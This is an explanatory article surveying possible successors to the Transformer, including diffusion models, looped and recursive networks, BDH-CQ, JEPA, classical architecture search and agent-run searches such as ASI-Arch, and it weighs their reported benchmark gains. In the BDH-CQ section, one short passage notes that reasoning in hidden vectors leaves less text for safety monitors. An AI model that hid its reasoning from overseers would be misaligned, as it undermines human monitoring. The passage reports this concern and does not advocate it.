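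Google's *DiffusionGemma* announcement (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) promised text generation up to four times faster. The model works on blocks of 256 tokens and finishes about 20 tokens per pass on average, so a block takes about 13 passes instead of 256. But each pass processes the whole block, so each finished token takes roughly 13 times as much arithmetic. The model is still faster because a GPU that generates one token at a time for one user spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. A server with many users can fill that waiting time with other people's requests, so the advantage should be smaller there.

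In Google's own tests, as reported in The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*, DiffusionGemma wrote 1,107 tokens per second, compared with 303 for a Gemma 4 model of the same size, but scored lower on all six quality tests. It averaged about 71% on a science exam and a programming test, while three Gemma 4 models averaged between 75% and 83%.

Inception, a start-up, sells diffusion models under the name Mercury. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports the company's comparison with other fast models. Mercury 2 answered in 1.7 seconds, compared with 14.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning switched on. On a science exam, Mercury 2 scored 74, Haiku 67 and Gemini 3 Flash 90. Google's earlier experiment, Gemini Diffusion, matched the small model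 Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in May 2025.

Mercury 2.5 followed in September 2026. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, Inception says it is, to its knowledge, the largest diffusion language model ever trained, but doesn't give a parameter count. If Inception is right, the model presumably has more than 100 billion parameters, because the title of a 2025 paper on LLaDA2.0, cited in *Dynamic Expert Sharing* (2026), mentions scaling to 100 billion. Inception says Mercury 2.5 is similar in quality to GPT-5.6 Luna (Low), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

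The developers reported all of these scores, and even they compare diffusion models with small, fast models rather than the strongest ones. On this evidence, diffusion is a faster way to run a Transformer, with some loss of quality. It would pass neither the absence test nor the majority test, because attention still does the sequence mixing.

### More computation before each word

A Transformer's depth is fixed, so it can run more steps of computation on a hard question only by writing out a chain of thought. Rohan Anil, formerly one of the heads of pre-training for Google's Gemini, regards this as a patch for a network that is too shallow, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). He objects that harder problems need longer written reasoning, which takes more time and money.

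A looped Transformer gets extra steps by running the same blocks again. If B is a group of blocks and h the vectors for the whole text, then

hᵣ₊₁ = B(hᵣ)

A looped Transformer that runs four blocks eight times has 32 layers of depth with the weights of four, and a user can ask for more rounds on harder problems. The Universal Transformer, an earlier design, reused its layers in this way but did badly in the 2021 tests by Narang and colleagues. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work, which has been more encouraging, and cites evidence that extra rounds improve results on some reasoning benchmarks and proofs that looped Transformers can simulate written reasoning of limited length.

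Looped Transformers can take a long time to train. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) left one out of a comparison because a full run would have taken about 97 days on eight GPUs, compared with five days for the recursive model the paper proposes.

Another approach, Coconut (2024), keeps the sequence of steps but drops the words. After each step, the model feeds its last hidden vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. A vector can hold several possible continuations, so the model doesn't have to commit to one. For example, when deciding whether a road map connects two towns, the model can represent all the towns reached so far in one vector and extend every route at once in the next step. However, a theoretical comparison cited by Engdahl and colleagues found that choosing tokens at random gives a model a natural way to sample and to count approximately. Engdahl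 and colleagues also note that Coconut relies on a training schedule that gradually replaces written steps with vectors. In control experiments, this schedule accounted for much of the improvement on logic problems, so it is unclear how much the vectors themselves contributed.

### Small recursive models

Much of the evidence for looping comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the input has two panels separated by a grey column, and the output marks the cells that are filled in both panels. A system usually gets two attempts at each answer.

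The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, keep a draft answer and a hidden state and pass them through a small network many times. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a simplified successor scores 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which is 5.4 and 0.5 points higher than TRM.

These recursive models learn a puzzle's examples during training rather than reading them before they answer. As *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, developers train them on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids rotated. The training data include the examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers used for scoring. The models therefore can't attempt a new puzzle without further training.

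The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined which parts of HRM mattered (ARC Prize, 2025). It found that the hierarchical design made little difference compared with a Transformer of similar size. Refining the answer repeatedly helped a lot, especially during training, but most of the performance came from memorising solutions to the specific test puzzles. This is the best independent result for the family, and it supports repeated refinement more than the hierarchical architecture.

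Ordinary Transformers have since done as well or better with the same kind of training. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that score, about level with HRM and TRM, for a small Transformer trained in an hour and a half on one consumer GPU. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter Transformer that took a little over four hours on one GPU, including training. The developers gave each cell its row and column as a position and trained the model to predict four tokens ahead. The four-token prediction alone raised the score from about 70% to 76%. Looping therefore seems unnecessary for a high score on these puzzles, at least when a model can train on their examples.

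The recursive models are also far too small to support many conclusions about language models. The largest that Engdahl and colleagues mention is HRM-Text, a language model with one billion parameters, which they say did well on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics.

### BDH and BDH-CQ

Pathway, a company in Palo Alto, combines looping with the ability to read a puzzle's examples. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) introduced its BDH architecture, which uses linear attention over a large set of units whose activations are all positive. BDH-CQ, which followed in August 2026, reads the example pairs one after another and updates a recurrent memory S. It then works on the question in a separate set of vectors, H:

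Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

Here Dₜ is the t-th example, U and F are learned functions, and S in the second line is the memory after the last example. After a set number of rounds, the system turns H into a grid. It writes no intermediate steps, and its weights do not change. Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret.

The looping does improve performance. When Engdahl and colleagues reduced it to the lowest level, the score on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 29.5% to 21%, while the cost fell by only 22%.

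BDH-CQ has 150 million parameters and solved 118 of the 400 puzzles (29.5%). Engdahl and colleagues calculate a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle, based on 0.85 seconds on a GPU that rents for $3 an hour. GPT-5.6 Luna (Low), a small OpenAI model set to use little reasoning, scores 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle, or about $0.008 after a price cut in July 2026. The claim that BDH-CQ costs one eleventh as much is based on the lower price.

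The ratio is shaky for several reasons. The same paper gives a cost of $0.00265 for the setting that solves the same 118 puzzles, which would make BDH-CQ about three times cheaper instead of eleven. Luna's figure is a retail price, while Pathway's is the cost of the hardware. The two systems probably also faced different puzzles, because ARC Prize reports records only on unpublished puzzle sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Luna is also a general language model, whereas BDH-CQ learned from ARC-style puzzles and solves only those.

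Neither score is near the frontier. The table below compares them with the scores of Claude Opus 5 and the small models that train on the test puzzles' examples. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for that model on unpublished puzzles. Two people who took an earlier version of the test scored 97% and 98%.

| System | Network | What it does with a new puzzle's examples | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
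|---|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ | Looped, with linear attention | Reads them into its memory | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Low) | Unpublished | Reads them as text | 34.2% |
| Vakde | Small Transformer | Trains on them | 44% |
| *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* | Small looped network | Trains on them | 50.0% |
| Cognizant | Transformer, 75 million parameters | Trains on them and reads one | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Unpublished | Reads them as text | 97.5% |

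BDH-CQ gets more than two thirds of the puzzles wrong, and its errors suggest that it often finds a rule that is close to the right one but not the same. On ConceptARC, a related collection in which every puzzle has three test grids, it solved 78% of the grids but only 59% of the puzzles. In 52 of 160 puzzles, it got one or two grids right and missed the rest. It also extends some rules much further than others. It applied new colour codes correctly in all 96 trials. But after seeing examples of two to four bars sorted by height, it sorted five bars correctly almost every time and eight bars only once in 24 attempts.

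The 29.5% result has little independent confirmation. The two auditors who reproduced it, from New York University and the Polish organisation Bielik AI, co-wrote the paper and tested the system without access to its weights. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-invented the Transformer, says he replicated the result himself, but Pathway (2026) also names him among its investors and advisers. The company says that early experiments from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters showed "Transformer-like scaling laws", but it did not publish the curves. If that means the scaling exponents match the Transformer's, any advantage in training compute would stay about the same as the model grows.

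BDH, which Pathway calls a post-Transformer architecture, has a memory in the same family as linear attention, and at least one of Manifold's questions counts linear attention as attention. The main weakness of such recurrent memories is that they lose details in long documents, and the puzzles are too short to test this. A grid has at most 900 cells, so three example pairs have at most 5,400.

Reasoning in vectors would also leave less text for people who monitor AI systems for safety. Because BDH-CQ returns only finished grids, Engdahl and colleagues could not tell from its wrong answers whether it had applied the right rule incompletely or a narrower rule completely. Scientists at Google, Meta and OpenAI have warned that AI may soon think in ways people don't understand, which would increase the risk of misalignment, according to a headline in Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh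 approach to reasoning*.

### Learning after training ends

Anil and Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, founded Core Automation to build models that keep learning while people use them. Tworek thinks the two ways a current model can adapt after release are both inadequate. The model can use new information in its context, but the context is limited and is lost when the conversation ends. Developers can also keep adjusting the weights, but this takes a lot of data and can destroy older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Tworek wants to build the learning procedure into the architecture.

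Titans, which Google researchers introduced around the start of 2025, does part of this. Titans replaces the delta rule's memory matrix S with a small neural network and trains that network by gradient descent as the text goes by. If the network were a single matrix, and one leaves out a term that carries each correction over to later tokens, the update would be

Sₜ = (1 − αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

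This rule is almost the same as Gated DeltaNet's, but α is now the share of the memory that fades at each token. Titans keeps ordinary attention for recent text and uses the new memory for older text, so it is closer to a hybrid than to a replacement. The published models had fewer than a billion parameters.

Nested learning, a later Google proposal, lets different parts of a model change at different speeds. Some weights would change with almost every token and others only after long stretches of text, so new information could gradually be stored in the more stable weights.

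Separating the speeds is meant to limit forgetting. Even a single matrix loses accuracy when keys overlap, and a memory that lasted for months would have this problem on a much larger scale. Companies with many users would also have to store a separate memory for each person or let one person's text affect the answers others receive.

BDH-CQ doesn't solve this problem, because its weights stay fixed while it adapts to a puzzle through its memory. It learns only in the sense that any model learns from its context. Core Automation's founders have described what an architecture would need, but they do not insist on dropping the Transformer. Anil adds that a design is worthless in practice if it can't run efficiently on real hardware, a constraint that also favoured the Transformer in 2017.

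### Predicting representations instead of text

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs, wants to change what a network learns to predict. His proposal is JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. Where a language model predicts the next token and many video models predict pixels, JEPA predicts a compressed description of the missing part. One network, the encoder E, turns the visible part x into a vector, a similar network E′ does the same for the hidden part y, and a predictor P tries to get from one vector to the other:

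loss = |P(E(x)) − E′(y)|²

In a video of a car driving past a tree, a model that predicts pixels is penalized for every leaf it puts in the wrong place, although nobody could foresee how the leaves will move. JEPA's encoder can omit the leaves and keep the car's position and speed. However, the formula also allows the encoders to omit everything. If both return the same vector for every input, the loss is zero and the model has learned nothing, so developers need extra measures to prevent this collapse. In Meta's video models, E′ is a slowly changing copy of E, and the training signal does not pass through it.

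Such a model can also plan if it learns how actions change the description. It predicts the next state from the present state and a possible action, and a program picks the action whose result is closest to the goal. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen before on command, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer. This kind of planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks, according to the article, but LeCun's company hopes to extend it to abstract problems, such as breaking a business goal into steps.

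V-JEPA 2, a model with about 1.2 billion parameters, uses Transformers for both its encoder and its predictor, which read patches of video instead of words. JEPA therefore competes more with next-token prediction than with the Transformer. If LeCun is right, language models could lose their lead to systems that learn from video and action, and those systems could still use attention in every layer.

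## Did classical architecture search find anything better than human designs?

People designed nearly all the architectures described so far by hand. In architecture search, an algorithm chooses the design. Between 2016 and 2021, architecture search produced better networks for recognising images and some Transformers that needed less training compute, but it did not produce the Transformer or a replacement for it.

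An architecture search has three parts (Li and Talwalkar, 2019, *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*). The search space is the set of designs the program can consider, the search method picks which designs to try, and the evaluation method estimates how good each one is. Suppose a network has ten layers, each with one of four widths and one of three activation functions. The space holds 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, designs. If training each one took an hour on one GPU, trying them all would take seven million years. The search method can therefore try only a tiny sample, and the evaluation should take much less computation than full training.

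### Zoph and Le's controller

Architecture search became popular after *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) reported designs that rivalled the best human ones. Its controller is a small LSTM that describes a network one choice at a time, much as a language model writes tokens. For each layer of an image network, it chooses the number, height and width of the filters, the small windows that a convolution applies to the picture. A program then builds the network, trains it for 50 passes over 45,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10 and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward R is the cube of that accuracy, so 90% accuracy gives a reward of 0.73 and 95% gives 0.86.

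The program then changes the controller's parameters in proportion to

(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ is the t-th choice, P is the probability the controller assigned to it, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the controller's parameters, and b is a moving average of earlier rewards. The update makes all of a network's choices more likely if its reward was above average and less likely if it was below. It can't separate the good choices from the bad ones within a network, so the controller needs a great many networks to learn from.

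Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) puts the time at three to four weeks, or roughly 20,000 GPU-days. The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, after Zoph and Le had tuned its training settings and added filters to every layer by hand. It did better than a similar human design (3.74%) but worse than the best human design (3.46%).

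For language, they searched for a recurrent cell, the formula that computes the new state hₜ and cell content cₜ from the current token and the previous state. The controller filled in a tree of operations. At each node it chose whether to add or multiply two inputs and which function to apply to the result: none, tanh, σ, or ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. One small cell of this kind is

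cₜ = (W₃ xₜ) × (W₄ hₜ₋₁)

hₜ = σ(ReLU(tanh(W₁ xₜ + W₂ hₜ₋₁) + cₜ₋₁) × ReLU(cₜ))

The actual search used larger trees, which allowed about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells. The controller tried 15,000 of them, and each was trained for 35 passes over Penn Treebank.

The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier network, but it used 54 million parameters and the earlier network used 24 million. A version with 25 million parameters scored 64.0. The cell's first few steps resembled those of an LSTM. When Zoph and Le replaced the LSTM in Google's translation system with the new cell, the English–German score rose by 0.5 BLEU points for the same amount of computation.

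The lead over hand-designed cells ended within a year, when an LSTM retuned by Melis and colleagues reached 58.3 on the same text. The two results come from different training methods, so they don't show which cell is better, but they suggest that the settings mattered more than the cell. Zoph and Le's search for their cell took about 10,000 CPU-days by Li and Talwalkar's count.

### Cheaper searches

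*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph and Vasudevan, 2017), which introduced the image network NASNet, reduced the computation needed by shrinking the search space. The controller designs only a small group of layers, called a cell, and the program stacks copies of it to build a network. A cell that works on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 can then be used in a larger stack for ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. The search still took 1,800 GPU-days, according to *SNAS* (2018), about a tenth of the computation the original method used.

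Most of the remaining compute went to training each candidate from scratch and then discarding its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced ENAS, in which every candidate is part of one large network. If two cells both apply tanh at node 3 to the output of node 1, they use the same weights for that step. Each candidate therefore starts with weights trained in earlier candidates, and searching for a recurrent cell takes about half a GPU-day.

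*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) dropped the separate controller. It computes every candidate operation at each node and adds the results, weighted by a softmax over learned scores. With scores of 1.2 for tanh, 0.3 for ReLU, 0.1 for leaving the input unchanged and −0.5 for σ, the weights are 0.52, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.10. Because the mixture changes smoothly with the scores, gradient descent can adjust them. The search alternates between a step on the network's weights, using the training data, and a step on the scores, using held-out data (*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, 2019). At the end it keeps the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch.

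### The comparison with random designs

A search method is useful only if it beats picking designs at random from the same space. Most early papers tested this poorly. ENAS used a single random cell as its baseline, and DARTS used the best of eight. Li and Talwalkar tried more than 300 random cells on Penn Treebank with the same compute as DARTS, stopping the weak ones early. They also combined random choice with shared weights by training one large network on random cells, using it to score 2,000 more, and then training the best ones from scratch.

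| Recurrent cell | Test perplexity | Search cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's cell, 25 million parameters | 64.0 | 10,000 CPU-days |
| ENAS | 56.3 as published, 58.6 in a rerun | At least 0.5 GPU-days |
| DARTS | 55.7 as published, 55.9 in a rerun | 2 GPU-days |
| Random cells, weak ones stopped early | 56.4 | 2 GPU-days |
| Random cells with shared weights | 55.5 and, in a second run, 56.5 | 1.25 GPU-days |
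| LSTM with an improved output layer, designed by hand | 54.4 | None |

The two runs of the last random method differ by 1.0, which is five times the gap between DARTS and the better run. With this much noise, the test can't show that any of these methods is better than chance. The hand-designed network beat them all, though Li and Talwalkar point out that their own cell would probably have improved with the same output layer.

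In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared three search methods with random selection, running each ten times. On Penn Treebank, randomly selected cells had an average validation perplexity of 60.1, compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO. On CIFAR-10, all three methods beat random designs, but by less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

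One reason is that the people who defined these search spaces had already made most of the design choices, including the operations, the number of nodes and the way to stack the cells, so nearly any design in a space performed well.

The other reason is the evaluation method. Yu and colleagues built a space of only 32 recurrent cells, trained each one ten times from scratch to measure its true quality, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from shared weights. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.004. In a space of image networks it was 0.195. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) suggests that this happens because every candidate changes the same weights, so none can reach its best performance.

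When Yu and colleagues trained image networks separately instead, the searches clearly beat random choice. Zoph and Le, who trained every candidate separately, had also found that their controller beat random search. The search methods therefore seem sound, and the main weakness was the shortcut that reduced the computation they needed.

### Better image networks

Image recognition was the clearest success. NASNet beat the best human design on ImageNet by 1.2 percentage points with 28% less computation. Smaller networks for phones can be compared more closely because they all have to stay within about 600 million multiply-add operations per picture. The figures in the table come from *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019), which introduced the last network listed. The GPU-days are not all for the same type of GPU.

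| Network | Origin | Error on ImageNet | Operations per picture | Search cost (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | Human | 28.0% | 300 million | None |
| ShuffleNet | Human | 26.3% | 524 million | None |
| NASNet-A | Controller | 26.0% | 564 million | 1,350–1,800 |
| AmoebaNet-C | Evolution | 24.3% | 570 million | 3,150 |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | 26.9% | 595 million | 1 |
| GDAS | Gradient descent | 26.0% | 581 million | 0.2 |

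NASNet-A beat ShuffleNet, a human design presented at the same 2018 conference, by only 0.3 points. AmoebaNet-C beat it by 2 points, a real improvement, and its search used the most compute of all. The gradient-based methods, which used little compute, roughly matched the human designs.

In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) used architecture search to find a small baseline network, then enlarged it with a fixed rule that increases depth, width and input resolution together. The largest version classified 84.3% of ImageNet images correctly, a record at the time, and was 8.4 times smaller and 6.1 times faster than the best existing convolutional network. Part of the gain came from the rule, which also improved networks designed by people. All these networks were still stacks of convolutions, then the standard design for image recognition.

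### The Evolved Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019), a Google paper, applied architecture search to the Transformer, using evolution instead of a controller. Each design is a list of 156 entries that specify the layers, their sizes, their connections and their activation functions. The program keeps a population of 100 designs. At each step, it draws 30 of them, copies the best and changes each entry of the copy with a probability of 2.5%. It then trains the new design, adds it to the population, draws another 30 and removes the worst.

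Training one candidate fully on English–German translation took ten hours on one of Google's chips. So and colleagues looked for a faster substitute, such as training on a fraction of the data, but none predicted the full result well enough. Image researchers had such a substitute in CIFAR-10, which takes about two hours and predicts performance on ImageNet well. So and colleagues instead gave each candidate a short training run and let only those above the average continue. This eliminated more than 13,000 of the 15,000 designs after the first run. By their figures, the search took about 33,000 chip-hours. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) estimates its cost at up to $150,000 and describes a gradient-based search that cost $1,250 and whose result was slightly better in three of four comparisons.

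The Evolved Transformer has wide convolutions in the lower part of each block, some in parallel branches, as well as a gated layer and the swish activation. The upper part is almost identical to the original Transformer's. It scored 0.7 BLEU points more than the Transformer at 7 million parameters, 0.5 more at about 60 million and 0.2 more at over 200 million. So and colleagues suspected overfitting at the largest size, and a deeper version with about 220 million parameters beat the Transformer by 0.3. With a few more tricks, the network set a record of 29.8 on the German test, while a human-designed convolutional network from the same year scored 29.7.

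The large open models described earlier did not adopt this block and still use attention followed by a feed-forward layer. However, SwiGLU, now the usual feed-forward layer, combines gating and swish. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le found swish in 2017 with an automated search over activation functions, although another group had already proposed nearly the same function by hand. Swish is probably the most widely used product of automated search in today's language models.

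### Primer

Two years later, *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched at a much lower level, over programs made of basic operations such as addition, matrix multiplication and taking a maximum. Attention was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them. Each candidate trained for a fixed amount of computing time, and its score was its perplexity at the end. A change that doubled the time per training step could therefore win if it cut the number of steps to a third.

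After trying about 25,000 programs, the search produced a Transformer with several changes, only two of which helped reliably. The first squares the output of ReLU in the feed-forward layer, so an input of 3 becomes 9, and −3 still becomes 0. The second adds a short convolution to the attention layer after the queries, keys and values are computed. Each number in the query for "sat" becomes a weighted sum of the numbers in the same position in the queries for "the", "cat" and "sat". Keys and values change in the same way, so a key can describe a short phrase. Other changes, such as multiplying the vectors by −1.12, had no effect, and one usually made the model worse.

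So and colleagues compared Primer with T5, a Google Transformer, at 537 million parameters. The third column of the table shows a T5 with RMSNorm, swish and gating, three refinements that were familiar by then.

| Target perplexity | Original T5 (chip-hours) | Refined T5 (chip-hours) | Primer (chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | Not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

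Primer's headline saving over the original T5 is a factor of 4.2, but the older refinements alone saved a factor of 3.4. Primer's saving over the refined model was only a factor of 1.2 at the same target and 2 at the lower one. The saving differs because a model of fixed size improves more and more slowly, so the weaker design needs a lot of extra training for the last small gain. So and colleagues acknowledge that training the baseline longer than necessary could inflate such ratios.

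Primer also held up at a larger size, 1.9 billion parameters, where it matched an ordinary Transformer on perplexity, and roughly on 27 language tasks, with a third of the training compute. When So and colleagues picked the best model size for each amount of training compute, the curves for the two designs were roughly parallel, so the compute-equivalent gain would stay about the same as compute grows. But these tests stopped far below the scale of the full GPT-3.

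SwiGLU became the standard choice instead of squared ReLU. The two overlap, since a gated layer that uses ReLU in place of swish computes squared ReLU when its two projections are the same. A developer who already had SwiGLU would therefore have gained less than the factor of 4.2 from Primer.

### Why no search produced the Transformer or its successor

Zoph and Le's search space contained 6 × 10¹⁶ cells, all recurrent. Each cell took the current token and the previous state as inputs and had no direct access to earlier tokens, so even an exhaustive search would have found only the best recurrent cell, not attention. The language search spaces in ENAS and DARTS had the same limit, even though the Transformer had already been published.

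"The Evolved Transformer" (So, Liang and Le) searched a space of 7 × 10¹¹⁵ designs, built to include the Transformer. Because the search aimed to improve networks without recurrence, the space contained no relative of Gated DeltaNet, which is recurrent.

Wider search spaces are harder to search from scratch. In Primer's space, 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer failed within five minutes of training. Both Primer's search and the Evolved Transformer's could make progress only from copies of the Transformer. When the Evolved Transformer search started from random designs, its best result had a perplexity of 5.23, worse than the plain Transformer's 4.75.

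A search that starts from the Transformer tends to stay near it. Suppose a successor differs from the Transformer in five entries and is better only when all five have changed. A single mutation in the Evolved Transformer's search has about a one in a hundred million chance (0.025⁵) of changing those five entries, and the new values would also have to be right. The search tried 15,000 designs. It could reach the successor in smaller steps only if each intermediate design performed well enough to survive. Language models can rewrite a whole design at once, so searches run by them avoid part of this difficulty.

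Even if a good design is in the search space, a small test may not reveal it. Zoph and Le trained each cell for a fixed number of passes over a small text, so their reward did not measure training speed, the Transformer's main advantage over the LSTM. Primer corrected this by limiting training time, but its search used models of about 35 million parameters on texts of 64 tokens. Attention needs only 2,080 comparisons per head for such a text, so a design with more efficient attention would have saved almost no computation, and the texts contained no distant information to retrieve.

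Small tests can also favour changes that help less in larger models. Primer's search selected an unusually wide feed-forward layer, which helped greatly at 35 million parameters but much less at larger sizes. Small tests can also cause a search to discard a design early if its gain grows with scale, as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM appears to.

Larger tests would reduce both errors, but every candidate would need the extra compute. The Primer search took about 27,500 chip-hours, at 1.1 hours per program. Training a single model with 1.9 billion parameters took up to 71,800 hours on a newer chip, so testing just a hundred candidates at that size could take about 7 million chip-hours.

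## What have searches run by AI systems found so far?

A language model can run an architecture search by editing a network's code, starting the training, reading the results and deciding what to try next. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) describes a very simple version. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 looks at a small Transformer for molecules, makes one change to the training program and trains the model for five minutes. It keeps the change if the error on held-out data falls and undoes it otherwise. One run has about 100 rounds. In a control experiment, the agent can adjust settings such as the learning rate but not the architecture. Without such a control, researchers can mistake a gain from better tuning for a gain from a new design.

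Classical search programs chose from options that people had listed in advance, and they learned only from scores. A language model writes code, so it can make any change that runs, including several at once. It can also use published research and its own notes on why earlier designs failed.

### ASI-Arch

The best-known search of this kind is ASI-Arch. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to try to improve DeltaNet, a linear-attention design that corrects its memory with the delta rule. An earlier version of the paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, called the system a demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research.

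In each round, the program gives a language model one of the ten best designs so far, four others as examples, and notes distilled from about 100 papers on linear attention. The model proposes a new design and writes the code. Other models check that the idea is new and that the code doesn't let the network see later tokens. The system then trains a network with 20 million parameters on a billion tokens, and another model writes up the likely reasons for the result. The score is

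fitness = ⅓ [σ(loss gain) + σ(benchmark gain) + J]

where J is a language model's rating of the design for qualities such as novelty and elegance.

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 such experiments. Of these designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet in the first test, so DeltaNet was not hard to beat at that size. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and called 105 "state of the art", though they had trained these models on only three tokens per parameter. They then trained five finalists with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

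The search's instructions ruled out ordinary softmax attention and required the layer's inputs and outputs to stay unchanged, so the result had to be another fast replacement for the attention layer. The system classified only 6.6% of the ideas in the 105 designs as original, and the rest as coming from the papers or from earlier experiments. The best designs mostly added gates and short convolutions. The winner, FusionGatedFIRNet, sends information through several parallel short-range and long-range paths, each with its own gate.

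### How much of the gain is luck?

The table shows average accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters. The search had used eight of the tests to score its designs, but not the other six. The last row is the average of the five finalists.

| Model | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
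| Mamba-2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average finalist | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

The headline result is that the best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times Mamba-2's gain of 0.34. The five finalists' average gain of 0.56 is a fairer estimate, because 0.97 is the best of five results. The finalists' overall scores have a standard deviation of 0.34. If they were equally good and differed only by chance, the best would be expected to score about 0.39 points above their average, and FusionGatedFIRNet scored 0.41 above it.

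Even that figure is uncertain, because 0.56 is only about one and a half standard errors from zero if DeltaNet's single score varies by chance as much as the finalists' scores do. The comparison is noisy enough that Gated DeltaNet beat plain DeltaNet in the same project's tests at 340 million parameters but trailed it at 1.3 billion, mostly because it scored 6.6 points lower on one set of yes-or-no questions. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that changing the random starting point or data order can move a benchmark score by 2% to 4%, even with 100 billion training tokens. Averaging over fourteen tests reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

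The gain also depends on the tests. FusionGatedFIRNet gained 1.52 points over DeltaNet on the tests used in the search, but only 0.25 on the new ones. The five finalists gained an average of 0.29 points on the new tests, while Mamba-2 scored a little below DeltaNet. So the designs are probably not worse than DeltaNet when trained on the same amount of text, and may be slightly better.

However, the finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. In the same GPU time, DeltaNet could have trained on 1.2 to 1.5 times as much text, which might cancel the gain. The comparison also does not include a Transformer with full attention.

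The number of successful designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, and Xu and colleagues infer that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. But trying designs at random, with a constant chance of beating DeltaNet, would produce the same straight line. Xu and colleagues didn't compare ASI-Arch with random designs, a control against which several classical searches had done poorly. They compared it with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program of the same type, and found that ASI-Arch produced usable designs in 37% of its attempts, compared with 8% for OpenEvolve. A 2026 paper, *ASI-Evolve*, reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it isn't independent confirmation.

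### A team of sixteen agents

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful search, in which sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra worked on Gated DeltaNet-2. Each copy had a different scientific background, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes. The program mostly chose agents whose recent designs had improved on the team's best, but it also favored those it had rarely chosen. In 80 rounds, the team trained and tested 63 designs, each with about 150 million parameters.

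The best one, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a vector to the memory matrix. The vector contributes the same information for every query, while the matrix's contribution depends on the query. When storing a value, CFDN corrects the vector first, and the matrix then learns from the remaining error. For example, if the value is 10, the vector predicts 4 and the matrix predicts 2, the error is 4. Moving the vector's prediction to 5 leaves an error of 3 for the matrix to learn from. An earlier version corrected the matrix first, which improved next-token prediction but made retrieval worse. Another agent noticed this and reversed the order.

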